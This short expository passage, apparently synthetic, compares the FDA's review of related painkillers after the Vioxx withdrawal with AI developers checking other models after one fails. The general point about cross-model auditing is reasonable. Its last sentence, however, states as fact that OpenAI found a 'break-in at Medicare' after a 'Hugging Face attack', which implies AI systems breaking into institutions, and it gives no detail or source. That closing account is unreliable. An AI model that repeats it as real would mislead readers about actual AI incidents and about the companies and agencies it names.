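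A finding about one model may apply to others. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, the FDA reviewed related painkillers. In 2005 it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra and asked for stronger heart warnings on the rest, including old drugs that millions of people already used. AI developers reuse tests, training methods and scaffolds from one model to the next, so a failure in one model is a reason to search the records of the others. OpenAI did such a search after the Hugging Face attack, which is how it found the break-in at Medicare.
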